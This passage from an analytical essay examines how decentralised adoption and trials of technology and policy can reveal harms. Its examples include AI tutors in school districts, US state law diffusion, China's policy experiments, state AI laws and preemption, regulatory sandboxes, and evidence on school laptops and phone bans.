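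Use of some AI tools is growing at about this speed. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating programming and other computer work to AI agents, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At that rate, use doubles about every 2.6 months, and a year's delay would multiply it by about 25. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes even faster growth among the company's own researchers. At that rate, a three-month delay would multiply use by about eight.

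Schools have adopted generative AI more slowly, though quickly by their own standards. Campos and Singleton (2026), in *AI Diffusion Gaps*, surveyed 1,254 American principals in the winter of 2025–26 and asked when teachers at their schools had begun using it. Only 6% reported any use by June 2022, rising to about 20% a year later and 90% by June 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, the share doubled about every 11 months. It can't double again from 90%, and the formula no longer applies once nearly everyone has adopted a technology. Any harm then continues at full scale until someone corrects it, and use within each school may also keep growing.

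### What differences between districts can teach

The hundred districts have so far been at a disadvantage because each held only a fragment of the data. But if they use the tutor differently, comparing them can help reveal a cause. Suppose the crises occur only in ten districts that let pupils use the tutor late at night, and that the rate there is 1 in 5,000. The expected number of cases in the pooled data is still ten, but all of them come from those districts. If night use made no difference, the chance of all ten cases falling there would be one in ten billion. A national rollout that allowed night use everywhere would have caused about a hundred crises and provided no such comparison.

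For this to work, the pool has to record how each district used the product as well as what went wrong. Investigators also have to be careful when searching for patterns afterwards. If they check a hundred features, each shared by a different set of ten districts, they should expect about one of those sets to include four or more of the ten cases by chance.

Districts that don't adopt the tutor also show how many crises happen without it in the same year. This comparison can disappear quickly as adoption spreads. By mid-2025, the large majority of American schools had at least one teacher using AI. Once people depend on a technology, it is also hard to find anyone willing to go without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, met this problem in an experiment that randomly allowed or forbade AI on software developers' tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they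 had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR concluded that its estimate of the time saved was probably too low.

Another difficulty is that districts choose for themselves whether to adopt AI. Schools that adopt it differ from those that don't in ways that also affect pupils' results, so a difference in results may be due to those circumstances rather than to AI. Statisticians call this *confounding*. According to K-12 Dive, the research organisation RAND found in a survey that 67% of low-poverty American districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2024, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. RAND also found that teachers in higher-poverty schools were less likely to use AI tools.

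As a hypothetical example, suppose equal numbers of low- and high-poverty schools adopt an AI tutor at those two rates, 67% and 39%. Suppose also that low-poverty schools score 0.5 SD higher for other reasons, and that the tutor lowers scores by 0.1 SD wherever it is used. About 63% of the adopters are then low-poverty schools, compared with 35% of the non-adopters. This difference raises the adopters' average by 0.14 SD relative to the non-adopters', so they score 0.04 SD higher despite the harm. Pooling more districts would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

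Comparing low-poverty adopters with low-poverty non-adopters would reveal the harm in this example, because poverty is the only other difference between adopters and non-adopters. Real schools differ in ways that are harder to record. In Campos and Singleton's survey, the best predictor of how far a school had built AI into its policies, training and teaching was whether the principal believed AI had improved learning. An enthusiastic principal may run a better school in other respects, or may have become enthusiastic because AI worked well there. Two schools that "use AI" may also use it quite differently. More than half of the principals said their school had no written AI policy, and Campos and Singleton point out that the same intervention can be a different treatment in each school.

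Researchers can remove some of this confounding by using earlier test scores to compare pupils who started at the same level. A lottery removes more. If a hundred schools want the tutor and fifty are picked at random to get it this year, enthusiasm should be about equal in both groups, and the other fifty lose only a year's use. A ministry could organise this nationally, or districts could agree to do it among themselves. Either way, the lottery has to happen before the schools buy the product, and half of those that want it have to agree to wait.

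## Do governments learn from each other's trials?

Even a well-run trial in one district helps pupils elsewhere only if other districts act on the result. Researchers call the spread of a policy from one government to others *policy diffusion*. Diffusion is easy to see in official records, but it doesn't prove that anyone has learned, because policies also spread for reasons unrelated to how well they work. Two neighbouring states may pass the same law because they share a problem, compete for the same employers or have heard from the same lobbyist.

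### Seven decades of American state laws

DellaVigna and Kim traced how 602 state laws, on subjects from education to guns, spread among the 48 contiguous American states between the 1950s and 2020. Most of the laws came from an existing database, and the other 53 came from working papers by economists who had thought them important enough to evaluate.

For each law and year, DellaVigna and Kim looked at which of the remaining states adopted the law next, to see whether states follow others that are nearby, have similar populations and economies, vote similarly for president, or have the same party in control. Suppose 16 other states have adopted a law. If location made no difference, about five of a state's 15 nearest neighbours should be among them. The measure of neighbours' adoption is close to 0 when five of the 15 have adopted the law, and close to its maximum of 1 when ten have.

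Until about 2000, location was the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a law. In the 1970s, a state whose neighbours scored 1 on this measure had 43% higher odds of adopting the law that year than a state whose neighbours scored 0. For states that voted similarly, the difference was only 11%. By the 2010s, the difference for neighbours had changed little, at 52%, but the difference for states that voted similarly had risen to 62%. Party control was the strongest predictor. Where one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature, the odds were 90% higher if states run by the same party had adopted the law.

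DellaVigna and Kim illustrate the change by simulating how a policy that California introduces in 2000 would spread. Under the patterns of the 1990s, it spreads mainly through the West. Under the patterns of the 2010s, it spreads to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

The influence of party control hardly fell when DellaVigna and Kim accounted for voters' opinions in surveys and migration between states, which suggests that party control doesn't simply reflect what voters want. They also found that when one party gained full control of a state after 1990, the state became about two percentage points more likely to adopt laws that suited that party, but no more likely to adopt neutral ones. Before 1990, gaining full control had no such effect.

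States split largely by party over expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Democratic states mostly joined early and Republican states joined late or stayed out, although a larger share of people in Republican states stood to benefit. The federal government paid the whole cost of covering newly eligible people until 2016 and 90% after that. States' politics did not predict how soon they joined the original Medicaid programme in the 1960s, which had broadly similar terms.

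Laws also spread faster than they used to. The chance that a state without a given law adopts it in a given year has risen from about 3% in the early decades to 5%. At these rates, about four of the other 47 states would have adopted a new law within three years in the early decades, and nearly seven would now. An evaluation can easily take three years, so faster copying may mean more states act before the results are in.

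DellaVigna and Kim divided the laws that economists had evaluated into effective ones, which improved some desirable outcome, and ineffective ones, whose effects were absent, harmful or mixed. Political party now plays a significant part in the spread of both kinds, which is discouraging, but the test doesn't show whether effective laws spread further or faster than ineffective ones. Legislators may also have voted before the evidence existed. A 2021 study they cite, on how the original Medicaid programme affected health, came out about fifty years after nearly every state had joined. DellaVigna and Kim had no measure of effectiveness for most of the 602 laws, and they accept that they can't judge its role in the spread of laws generally.

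### Copying success and dropping failure

DellaVigna and Kim's data also leave out repeals, which they describe as rare. This is a serious gap for learning about harm, since the most useful response to a neighbour's failure may be to drop the same policy at home. Volden (2016), in *Failures*, looked for this response in American welfare reform between 1997 and 2002. States had just gained wide freedom to design their own rules for moving people from welfare into work. Volden compared states in pairs and found that when both had the same policy and it failed in one, the other became much more likely to abandon it. A policy counted as failing if it didn't get recipients into jobs, shrink the welfare rolls or reduce poverty.

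An earlier study by Volden (2006) found a similar response to success in the Children's Health Insurance Program, which insures children whose families earn slightly too much for Medicaid. States were more likely to copy the programme's features from states that had insured more of their poor children.

*Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?* (Boehmke, 2009) uses simulated data to show that comparing states in pairs can severely exaggerate how much they imitate each other. Suppose three states adopt the same rule in successive years, each after its own debate and without looking at the others. The second state resembles the first, and the third resembles both, so the usual method counts three cases of copying where there were none. Counting only cases where there was still something to copy gives much more accurate results.

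Volden's study of failures is less exposed to this problem, because it starts with pairs of states that both already have the policy. A recession could still make the policy fail in both states at once, and each could then drop it because of its own experience. But Volden also found that states with more professional legislatures responded more strongly to failures elsewhere. These legislatures typically have more staff to study other states' results, so at least some of the response was probably real learning. The response was also stronger between ideologically similar states, which suggests that a warning may have little effect on states with different politics.

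Welfare and children's insurance were unusually easy to learn from because the federal government helped to pay for both programmes and collected figures from every state. A legislator could look up how another state was doing, but no comparable figures existed for Utica's weapons scanners.

A government may change little even after a clear result from its own trial. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of "nudges", small changes such as a reworded letter to residents. The cities kept using the nudge after 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which ones. The strongest predictor was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent, since cities were less likely to keep a nudge that had required a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute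 this largely to organisational inertia. Their finding suggests that a school district may find it easier to change a setting in an AI product it already uses than to adopt or abandon a product, whatever its trial found.

### What China's central government learns from its trials

China's central government varies its trials by place, like the central government in Cai and Treisman's model. In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 trials that central ministries and commissions had launched since 1980. The figures below come from that working paper, and the journal version (2025) reaches the same main conclusions.

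A ministry usually begins by publishing guidelines and choosing provinces, whose governments then pick cities or counties as trial sites. More sites may follow in later waves. The average trial lasted a little over two years, and 54% of the policies eventually became national. Most of the others stopped expanding, since ministries rarely cancel a trial openly. This may spare officials some embarrassment, but other regions then have to guess what went wrong.

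China's planning commission says that trial sites should be "fairly representative" of the country, but in 80.7% of the trials the sites were richer on average than the places left out. If income had played no part in the choice, this should have happened about half the time. For example, the seven cities and provinces that tested carbon trading from 2011 included Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of this pattern to officials' incentives. Local politicians with good prospects of promotion were keener to take part, and ministers favoured places where they had political ties.

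Choosing unusual sites causes *site selection bias*, an error that occurs when trial sites differ from the places where the policy will later apply. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.2 SD in well-equipped schools and lowers them by 0.1 SD in all others. If 80% of the trial schools are well equipped, scores in the trial will rise by 0.14 SD on average. If only 30% of the country's schools are well equipped, national use will lower scores by 0.01 SD on average, and scores will fall in 70% of schools. As with confounding, a larger trial would not correct the error.

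Local officials also tried harder during trials than they or other officials did afterwards. Governments at the trial sites spent almost 5% more on the policy area being tested, such as farming or health. Places that adopted a policy when it went national did not increase their spending in the same way.

A well-informed ministry could allow for all this when it read the results. To find out whether ministries did, Wang and Yang looked for luck that could improve a county's results without improving the policy. Chinese counties earn money by converting farmland for building. Counties with flatter land can convert more of it, and demand for building land changes with national interest rates. A change in rates can therefore bring a much larger windfall to a flat county than to a hilly one, whatever policies they are testing.

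When a county's land revenue doubled in a year through luck, the policy being tested there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to be adopted nationally. The extra money may have paid for a better trial, or it may just have made the county look prosperous. Either way, the ministry credited the policy with results that counties without the windfall couldn't expect.

Land revenue had a modest effect, but changes of local leader had a larger one. If a city's party secretary was replaced during a trial by someone whose incentive to seek promotion was one standard deviation stronger, the policy became 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. Changes of leader before the trial had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that these cities were simply different from the start.

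When policies were extended nationally, their effect on local economic growth was on average 74% smaller outside the trial sites. Some of this decline would have happened even with representative sites and ordinary effort, because a ministry that promotes the trials with the best results will also promote some that were lucky. But places that resembled the trial sites benefited more than others, as one would expect if unrepresentative sites had misled the ministries.

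Later stages of a long trial can correct an early mistake. One reform, tried in more than 1,100 counties between 2003 and 2013, let provinces bypass city governments and administer counties directly. Richer counties gained from it and poorer ones lost. The counties chosen in the first two years were much richer than the rest, so a government deciding then would have seen mostly the gains. By 2007 the sites were poorer than average. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. The government ended the trial in 2015 without making the reform national.

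The US states that are first to pass a new law may be a fairer sample than China's trial sites. DellaVigna and Kim found that larger and richer states were no more likely than others to go first, although more urban states were. However, party loyalty now affects who pays attention to the first states' results.

### Where China's ideas come from

Wang and Yang's records begin only once a ministry has taken up an idea. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) covers the earlier stage by tracing policy terms through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80% of new policies began with local governments. Two thirds of these spread to several other cities within three years, and nearly a quarter became national trials or orders. By this measure, policy experiments in China depended heavily on local initiative.

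However, politics influenced which policies local officials copied. When the politician who had created a policy left office, the rate at which other places adopted it fell by about 40%. The policy had not become any worse, so its spread must have depended partly on someone advocating for it. Cities were also less likely to learn from each other if their leaders were rivals for promotion because they had similar ages and careers. Luo and colleagues give the example of licence plates, which Shanghai auctions and Beijing allots by lottery.

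After 2013 the central government tightened its control. Officials who came up with new policies lost their advantage in promotion, while those who quickly carried out central orders gained one. The average central order reached nearly three times as many cities as before, so centralisation overcame some of the rivalry. But industrial policies from the centre suited local industry 18–22% less well, and some provinces with little wind built wind farms. Luo and colleagues estimate that the costs of centralisation were more than four times the benefits, with about ¥400 billion in lost output a year.

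This supports Hayek's case for local decisions, at least for industrial policy, where success depends on what a region already makes. The estimate applies less well to warnings about a faulty product, because they need little local tailoring and rivalry between cities would only slow them down.

### Are separate AI laws experiments?

American states have written their own AI laws while Congress argues over a national one. Other states can learn from such a law only after it takes effect and someone measures what it changes. So far, other legislatures have usually acted before then.

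Colorado passed the first broad state law in 2024, imposing duties on companies that make or use "high-risk" AI in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. Lawmakers began working on revisions as soon as the governor signed it, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May. The state never implemented the original (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). When automated tools materially influence an important decision, the new law requires disclosures and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

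Colorado therefore changed its law without having seen any results from it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, including pressure from the Trump administration and the European Union's decision to delay its own AI Act. The new law also drops the requirement for impact assessments, which could have given evaluators records to work with. Other states hadn't waited for results either. Virginia's legislature passed a bill similar to Colorado's original law in early 2025, a year before that law was due to start, though the governor vetoed it.

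In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its rules will cost businesses. The objection is reasonable, but a full evaluation would also have to count the wrongly refused jobs and loans that the law is meant to prevent, starting before the law takes effect. Crenshaw also asks the state to delay the rules for at least a year or phase them in. Phasing them in could help evaluators too, because it is easier to tell which duties had an effect if they start at different times.

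California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's new law, and Zweifel-Keegan describes the two states' thresholds for coverage as "vastly different". But comparing two states provides little more information than a school trial with one school in each group. A company that operates in both may also find it simplest to follow the stricter rule everywhere, which would leave no difference to study.

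New York adopted California's approach to regulating the most advanced AI models before California's law had taken effect. The California law, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's text. Matching laws are easier for companies to follow, and a state that fears a disaster may not want to wait for evidence. But New York chose this approach because it seemed sensible, without knowing whether it worked, and the more closely the two laws match, the less anyone can learn by comparing them.

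New York City's rule on automated hiring tools is a rare case of a trial that outside researchers checked. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use these tools to publish bias audits of them. Within months, researchers led by Lucas Wright had examined the websites of 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. The result is still useful to any state considering a similar rule, though it is more informative about whether employers complied than about whether hiring became fairer.

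### Sandboxes

Utah has run something closer to a deliberate trial. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which began work in 2024, can temporarily relax rules for a company that agrees to supervision and shares information. The office first studied mental-health chatbots, and the legislature drew on this work when it passed a law on them in 2025. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose software renews routine prescriptions. Under the agreement, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software renews drugs in that class on its own.

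This is staged deployment on a small scale, and the reviews should show how often doctors disagree with the software. Without a comparison group, they can't show whether patients do better or worse than with ordinary renewals. By the rule of three, even 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 80.

Arrangements like Utah's are called *regulatory sandboxes*. A regulator lets selected firms test a product for a limited time, under supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules. The European Union's AI Act requires each member country to set one up or share one, originally by August 2026, although EU institutions agreed in May to delay much of the Act. When a firm leaves a sandbox, the authority must write a report on the results and lessons, but the public can read it only if both the firm and the authority agree. A firm whose product did badly has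 a reason to refuse, so the published reports may give too favourable a picture. National authorities must also report each year on what they have learned from their sandboxes, which could spread some lessons from failures.

Sandboxes have spread faster than evidence about them. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known early one in 2016, and by late 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 for financial technology, in 57 jurisdictions. Also in 2020, economists at the Bank for International Settlements estimated that firms admitted to the British sandbox went on to raise about 15% more capital. This is evidence that sandboxes help firms attract investors, but it doesn't show whether customers came to less harm, which a government would want to know before copying the idea for safety reasons. Regulators also choose which firms to admit, so results from sandboxes are open to the same kind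 of selection bias as those from China's trials.

### The dispute over federal override

While states were passing these laws, some members of Congress were trying to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were seeking support for a new version (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt since then. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*).

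In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, followed with a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that Trahan's revised bill and two other major proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, though none of the three had become law.

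Critics of the patchwork argue that companies have to meet different definitions and deadlines for the same product. Crenshaw makes this case against Colorado's draft rules, which in the Chamber's view differ unnecessarily from similar federal and state ones. Large developers can more easily afford lawyers to track the differences than small ones can. Defenders reply that states can act while Congress is deadlocked, and that a national rule adopted too early could entrench a mistake everywhere. They also cite Brandeis's description of states as laboratories.

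The laboratory argument suits some AI laws better than others. A state law on how employers or schools use AI mostly affects that state's own residents, so states with the law can be compared with states without it. Overriding such laws would prevent these comparisons, which could be valuable, although few people are making them yet. Laws on how developers build and test their most advanced models also affect people in other states, because a company usually sells the same model in every state. If California's law makes a model safer, it does so for people in Texas too, so comparing harm in the two states wouldn't show whether the law had worked. It would be better to compare developers that the law covers with those it doesn't, or the same developer's practices before and after the law took effect.

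A three-year override of state laws on development might therefore prevent less learning from comparisons between states than Brandeis's image suggests. It could still remove a lot of protection, and a lot of information if the state laws would have made developers disclose more than a federal law does. An override could make up for some of this by requiring the same disclosures nationally and publishing them in a form that researchers can compare.

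## What did computers and phones in schools teach, and how fast?

Most state AI laws are too new for anyone to know what they changed, but school technology has a longer record. For two decades, governments, cities and individual schools have each decided when to hand out laptops and tablets or ban phones. Some of these decisions are old enough to show how long it took to learn something useful from them, and whether anyone acted on it.

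### One Laptop per Child

One Laptop per Child was an international programme that tried to improve learning in poor regions by giving children cheap laptops for school and home. Peru's government began its version in rural primary schools in 2009, according to *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024). A lottery decided which of the schools in the study received laptops.

The first working paper came out in February 2012, about three years after the rollout began. The journal version, *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2017), covers 318 schools after 15 months of use. The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used them much more in class and at home. Cristia and colleagues found no effect on mathematics or language scores, but saw some signs of better general reasoning.

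By the time this result came out, the programme had already reached 36 countries and distributed more than two million laptops, according to EduTechDebate, a website about technology in education. The laptops cost about $200 each, or some $400 million in total, and some of the buyers were countries that spent about $48 a year on each primary pupil. VoxDev's *One Laptop Per Child* puts the eventual total at over 40 countries, so most of the countries that ever joined did so before the first large trial had results.

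A 15-month trial could have missed benefits that build up slowly. *Laptops in the Long Run*, published in 2025, covers 531 Peruvian schools over ten years and reports no significant effect on school performance, on finishing primary or secondary school, or on going to university. It also reports some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly. Long-term effects could only be measured by waiting, and these results came 16 years after the first deliveries. They don't show that computers are useless in all schools. *Teaching, technology and test scores* (Hall and Lundin, 2023) notes in its review of earlier research that almost none of the schools in the first trial had internet access, and that technology tends to work better when teachers use it for a specific purpose.

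### Los Angeles buys iPads

The Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, learned faster because its failure was obvious. In June 2013 its board approved a $30 million contract with Apple, the first part of a plan to give every pupil an iPad loaded with lessons from the publisher Pearson. The full plan would have cost around $1 billion. Within weeks of the first deliveries that autumn, about 300 high-school pupils had removed the filter that blocked games and social media, and the district stopped letting them take the iPads home.

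The district had hired the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme. In September 2014 the evaluators reported that they had visited 245 classrooms and seen only one teacher using the Pearson lessons. By then the superintendent had suspended the contract, after journalists obtained emails showing that he and his staff had been in touch with Apple and Pearson before the bidding opened. Pupils, reporters and evaluators had each exposed a different fault, all within about a year. The district later recovered $6.4 million in a settlement over the software.

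The evaluators could see that teachers weren't using the lessons, but they couldn't tell whether iPads help children learn because they had no comparable group of schools without iPads.

Other districts kept buying devices afterwards, though perhaps more carefully. Hall and Lundin cite a national survey in which 42% of American district leaders said they had a device for every elementary pupil when the pandemic began, and 84% said so a year later. The lessons from Los Angeles were mostly about procurement, filters and unfinished software, so a district could apply them all and still buy a laptop for every child.

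### Sweden and Norway go digital, then return to books

Swedish schools began giving each pupil a computer in about 2007 or 2008. The first credible study of the effects on a large number of pupils appeared in November 2019, when about three quarters of pupils in grades 7–9 already had a computer from their school. Because schools had started in different years, Hall, Lundin and Sibbmark (2019), in *Hur påverkas studieprestationer i skolan av en dator per elev?*, could take the change in results at schools after they handed out computers and subtract the change over the same period at schools that hadn't. For example, if scores rose by 2 points in the first group and by 3 in the second, the estimated effect would be a loss of 1 point.

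This method, called *difference-in-differences*, works only if the two groups' results would have changed in the same way without the computers. Hall and colleagues checked that the groups' results had moved together before the computers arrived. They also left out pupils who received a computer in their first term of grade 7, since families might have chosen a school for its computers. That left nearly 50,000 pupils in 26 municipalities, about 15% of whom received a device partway through lower secondary school.

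On average, the devices made no detectable difference. The estimated effect for Swedish was a loss of 0.008 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 0.06 to a gain of about 0.04. It is about three times as precise as the estimate from a typical large school trial. However, it compares having one's own device with sharing the school's computers, because no school in the study had given up computers entirely.

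The average may hide some harm. Pupils whose parents had no education beyond upper secondary school fell behind other pupils in mathematics by 0.016 SD per term, or nearly 0.1 SD over three years, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. Tablets appeared to lower results in Swedish by 0.034 SD per term, which would be 0.2 SD over three years, but only about 1,100 pupils in the study had one. Hall and Lundin repeated the study for grades 4–6 and again found no important average effect, but the children of highly educated parents gained slightly in Swedish and English. Both studies suggest that personal devices may widen gaps between pupils, which a school would miss if it looked only at its average.

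In Norway too, local authorities choose what their schools buy. *Konsekvenser av skjerm i skolen* (2023), a report by the government's commission on screen use (Skjermbrukutvalget), found that 82% of pupils in grades 1–4 and about 95% of older ones had their own device by the 2022–23 school year. Some areas adopted devices faster than others, which might have allowed a comparison like the Swedish one, but the differences didn't last. In Trøndelag county, the share of the youngest pupils without a device fell from 42% to 15% in one year. The commission wrote that research was lagging behind what teachers were doing.

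At least one municipality, Bærum, near Oslo, had evaluated tablets in its own schools. Researchers who followed the first schools there to use them, from 2014 to 2016, found no substantial effect on reading in grades 1 and 2, according to Utdanningsforskning, a Norwegian website that summarises education research. The municipality's *Evaluering av digital skolehverdag* (2017) reported few and inconsistent effects on results, but found that pupils were happy and felt more motivated. Another council could read these findings as a reason not to spend money on tablets, or as reassurance that tablets were popular and did no harm.

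Norwegian municipalities also duplicated each other's work. Each one had to check that digital materials were accessible and protected pupils' privacy. *Elever og lærere mangler læremidler* (2025), a statement from Riksrevisjonen, the national audit office, called this an inefficient use of resources for the country as a whole. Nearly two decades after computers began spreading through schools, the auditors asked the education ministry to share more information with municipalities about how printed and digital materials affect learning.

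The change of course came from national politicians. Sweden's government began paying for more printed textbooks in 2023. According to Kommunal Rapport's *Regjeringen vil lovfeste tilgang til fysiske lærebøker* (2026), Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in June 2026 that earlier governments had given screens too large a place in schools and that pupils' reading, writing and arithmetic had suffered. Since August, Norway's national curriculum has included an instruction to be especially careful with screens in grades 1–4. The government also wants a law requiring schools to have printed materials available, on top of 535 million kroner in grants for books. The proposed duty is mild, because the education ministry's consultation paper, Kunnskapsdepartementet's *Forslag til endringer i opplæringsloven og privatskoleloven* (2026), leaves the subjects and the number of books to municipalities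 and schools.

In November 2026, Oslo dropped its rule that primary schools must provide a device for every pupil. The Express Tribune's *From screens in class to smart glasses, Norway rethinks new technologies* (2026) reports that a third-grade teacher, Pål Ludvig Finstad, had received a written warning from his school's administration after he put his class's tablets away for a while because some pupils were struggling to read and write. Oslo's policy was local from the state's point of view, but it was a central decision for Finstad's classroom, and it discouraged the kind of small trial that, by Hayek's argument, he should have been free to run.

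### Are devices to blame for falling reading scores?

Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, told AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that screens had probably arrived "before we had sufficient knowledge about their effects". His criticism of the rollout is fair, but it doesn't establish that screens caused the decline.

Norway's reading score in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, fell from 499 in 2018 to 477 in 2022, a large decline of about 0.2 standard deviations. In 2025 Norway was below the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in reading, mathematics and science, and Kommunal Rapport's *Pisa-undersøkelsen* (2026) reports that 34% of its tenth-graders are weak readers. But reading scores fell across the world, according to Schwartz's *3 Takeaways from the Latest PISA Test of Reading, Math, and Science* (2026), and Undervisningsministeriet's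 *PISA-undersøgelse* (2026) reports that Denmark had its worst results ever in the same round. A cause that Norway shares with many other countries, such as the pandemic or phones at home, could explain much of the fall.

The best direct evidence against screens comes from studies in which people read the same text on paper and on screen. Skjermbrukutvalget reviewed such studies and concluded that people understand long informational texts better on paper, though the difference matters less for strong readers. This is a good reason to give pupils books, but the studies measure only how well someone understands a single text, and years of reading on screens could have a larger or smaller effect. In a 2024 survey that the ministry cites, only 3% of Norwegian school leaders said that pupils in grades 1–4 read longer texts mostly on screen, compared with 32% for grades 8–10.

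If Sweden's average result applied to Norway, personal devices would account for less than a third of the 2018–2022 fall, and possibly none of it. The tablet result of 0.2 SD over three years would match the whole decline, and most Norwegian devices in the early grades are tablets. But the pupils tested in 2022 had started school about ten years earlier, when few young children had a tablet, so schools' devices are probably a minor cause of the fall so far. Their effect on children who learned to read with tablets is much less certain.

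### Why phone-ban studies disagree

Schools have mostly chosen their own phone rules, and at different times, so researchers have used the Swedish method here too. In *Ill Communication*, Beland and Murphy (2016) asked 91 schools in four English cities when they had restricted phones and linked the answers to national test records. Results rose by about 0.06 SD after a ban. The lowest-achieving quarter of pupils gained about 0.14 SD, while the highest-achieving gained nothing. In *The impact of banning mobile phones in Swedish secondary schools*, Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2020) repeated the study on a larger sample of schools. They found no effect and could rule out even small gains.

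In Norway, Abrahamsson's *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024) reports that after schools banned phones, bullying fell, girls' grades improved and girls sought specialist help for psychological symptoms less often. But when Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English secondary schools, 20 with strict phone rules and 10 with permissive ones, they found no difference in mental wellbeing (SMART Schools study, 2025). Pupils at the strict schools used their phones less during the school day, but their total use was not clearly different.

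These results conflict less than they seem to. Abrahamsson followed schools before and after a ban, while Goodyear and colleagues compared different schools at one point in time. If schools with more unhappy pupils are more likely to ban phones, a real benefit might not show up in the second kind of comparison, although the researchers adjusted for several differences between schools. Thirty schools is also a small sample for detecting a modest effect. The English bans that Beland and Murphy studied date largely from before most teenagers had smartphones, so phones had changed by the time of the later studies.

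The effect of a phone ban also depends on the rules and devices a school already has. Skjermbrukutvalget noted that many Norwegian schools already restricted phones, so a national rule might add little, and that pupils can still reach social media on their school devices when their phones are locked away. In schools where every pupil has a laptop, a phone ban may therefore remove only one source of distraction.

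A study from Florida suggests another reason, which is how soon researchers measure the effects. The state required schools to restrict phones in 2023. Because the rule covered every school, *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) compared schools in one large district where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose in the first year as teachers enforced the rule, and test scores improved in the second, so an evaluation that stopped after a year would have recorded mainly the harms.

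### Where the causal evidence came from

| Case | Start | First usable result | Delay | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops in Peru | 2009 | February 2012 | About 3 years | Schools chosen by lottery |
| iPads in Los Angeles | Autumn 2013 | September 2014 | About 1 year | None |
| Personal computers in Sweden | 2007–08 | November 2019 | About 12 years | Schools that started in different years |
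| Phone bans in England | Early 2000s | 2015–16 | More than 10 years | Schools that started in different years |

Los Angeles learned fastest, but only that its programme wasn't working as planned. Peru, which had planned a comparison in advance, measured the effect on pupils in about a quarter of the time Sweden took. Peru's earlier result didn't help the countries that had already bought their laptops. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule.

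Decentralisation contributed to the Swedish and English evidence, because researchers could compare schools that acted early with those that acted later. But the studies also needed national tests that every pupil sat and central records that linked pupils to schools. There was no record of which schools had adopted what, and when, so Hall and colleagues had to send a questionnaire to 299 schools, 80 of which never answered.

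Much of the 12-year delay was therefore avoidable. In Hall and colleagues' sample, the largest jump in adoption came between 2011 and 2012, and the pupils affected had taken their final national tests by 2015. With a simple register of adoption dates, someone could have run the same comparison about four years earlier, before another quarter of Sweden's lower secondary pupils received a device. Norway now has a similar chance to learn from its return to books. If the ministry paid its next round of book grants to municipalities in random order, the national reading tests could show within a few years whether the books had helped.

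## What are schools learning from AI?

Schools have adopted AI much faster than they adopted laptops, so researchers have less time to find out how it affects pupils before nearly everyone uses it. Countries have introduced it in very different ways. South Korea planned one national programme, Estonia gave every upper secondary school the same app and began a trial of it, and American school districts mostly decide for themselves.

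### South Korea's AI textbooks

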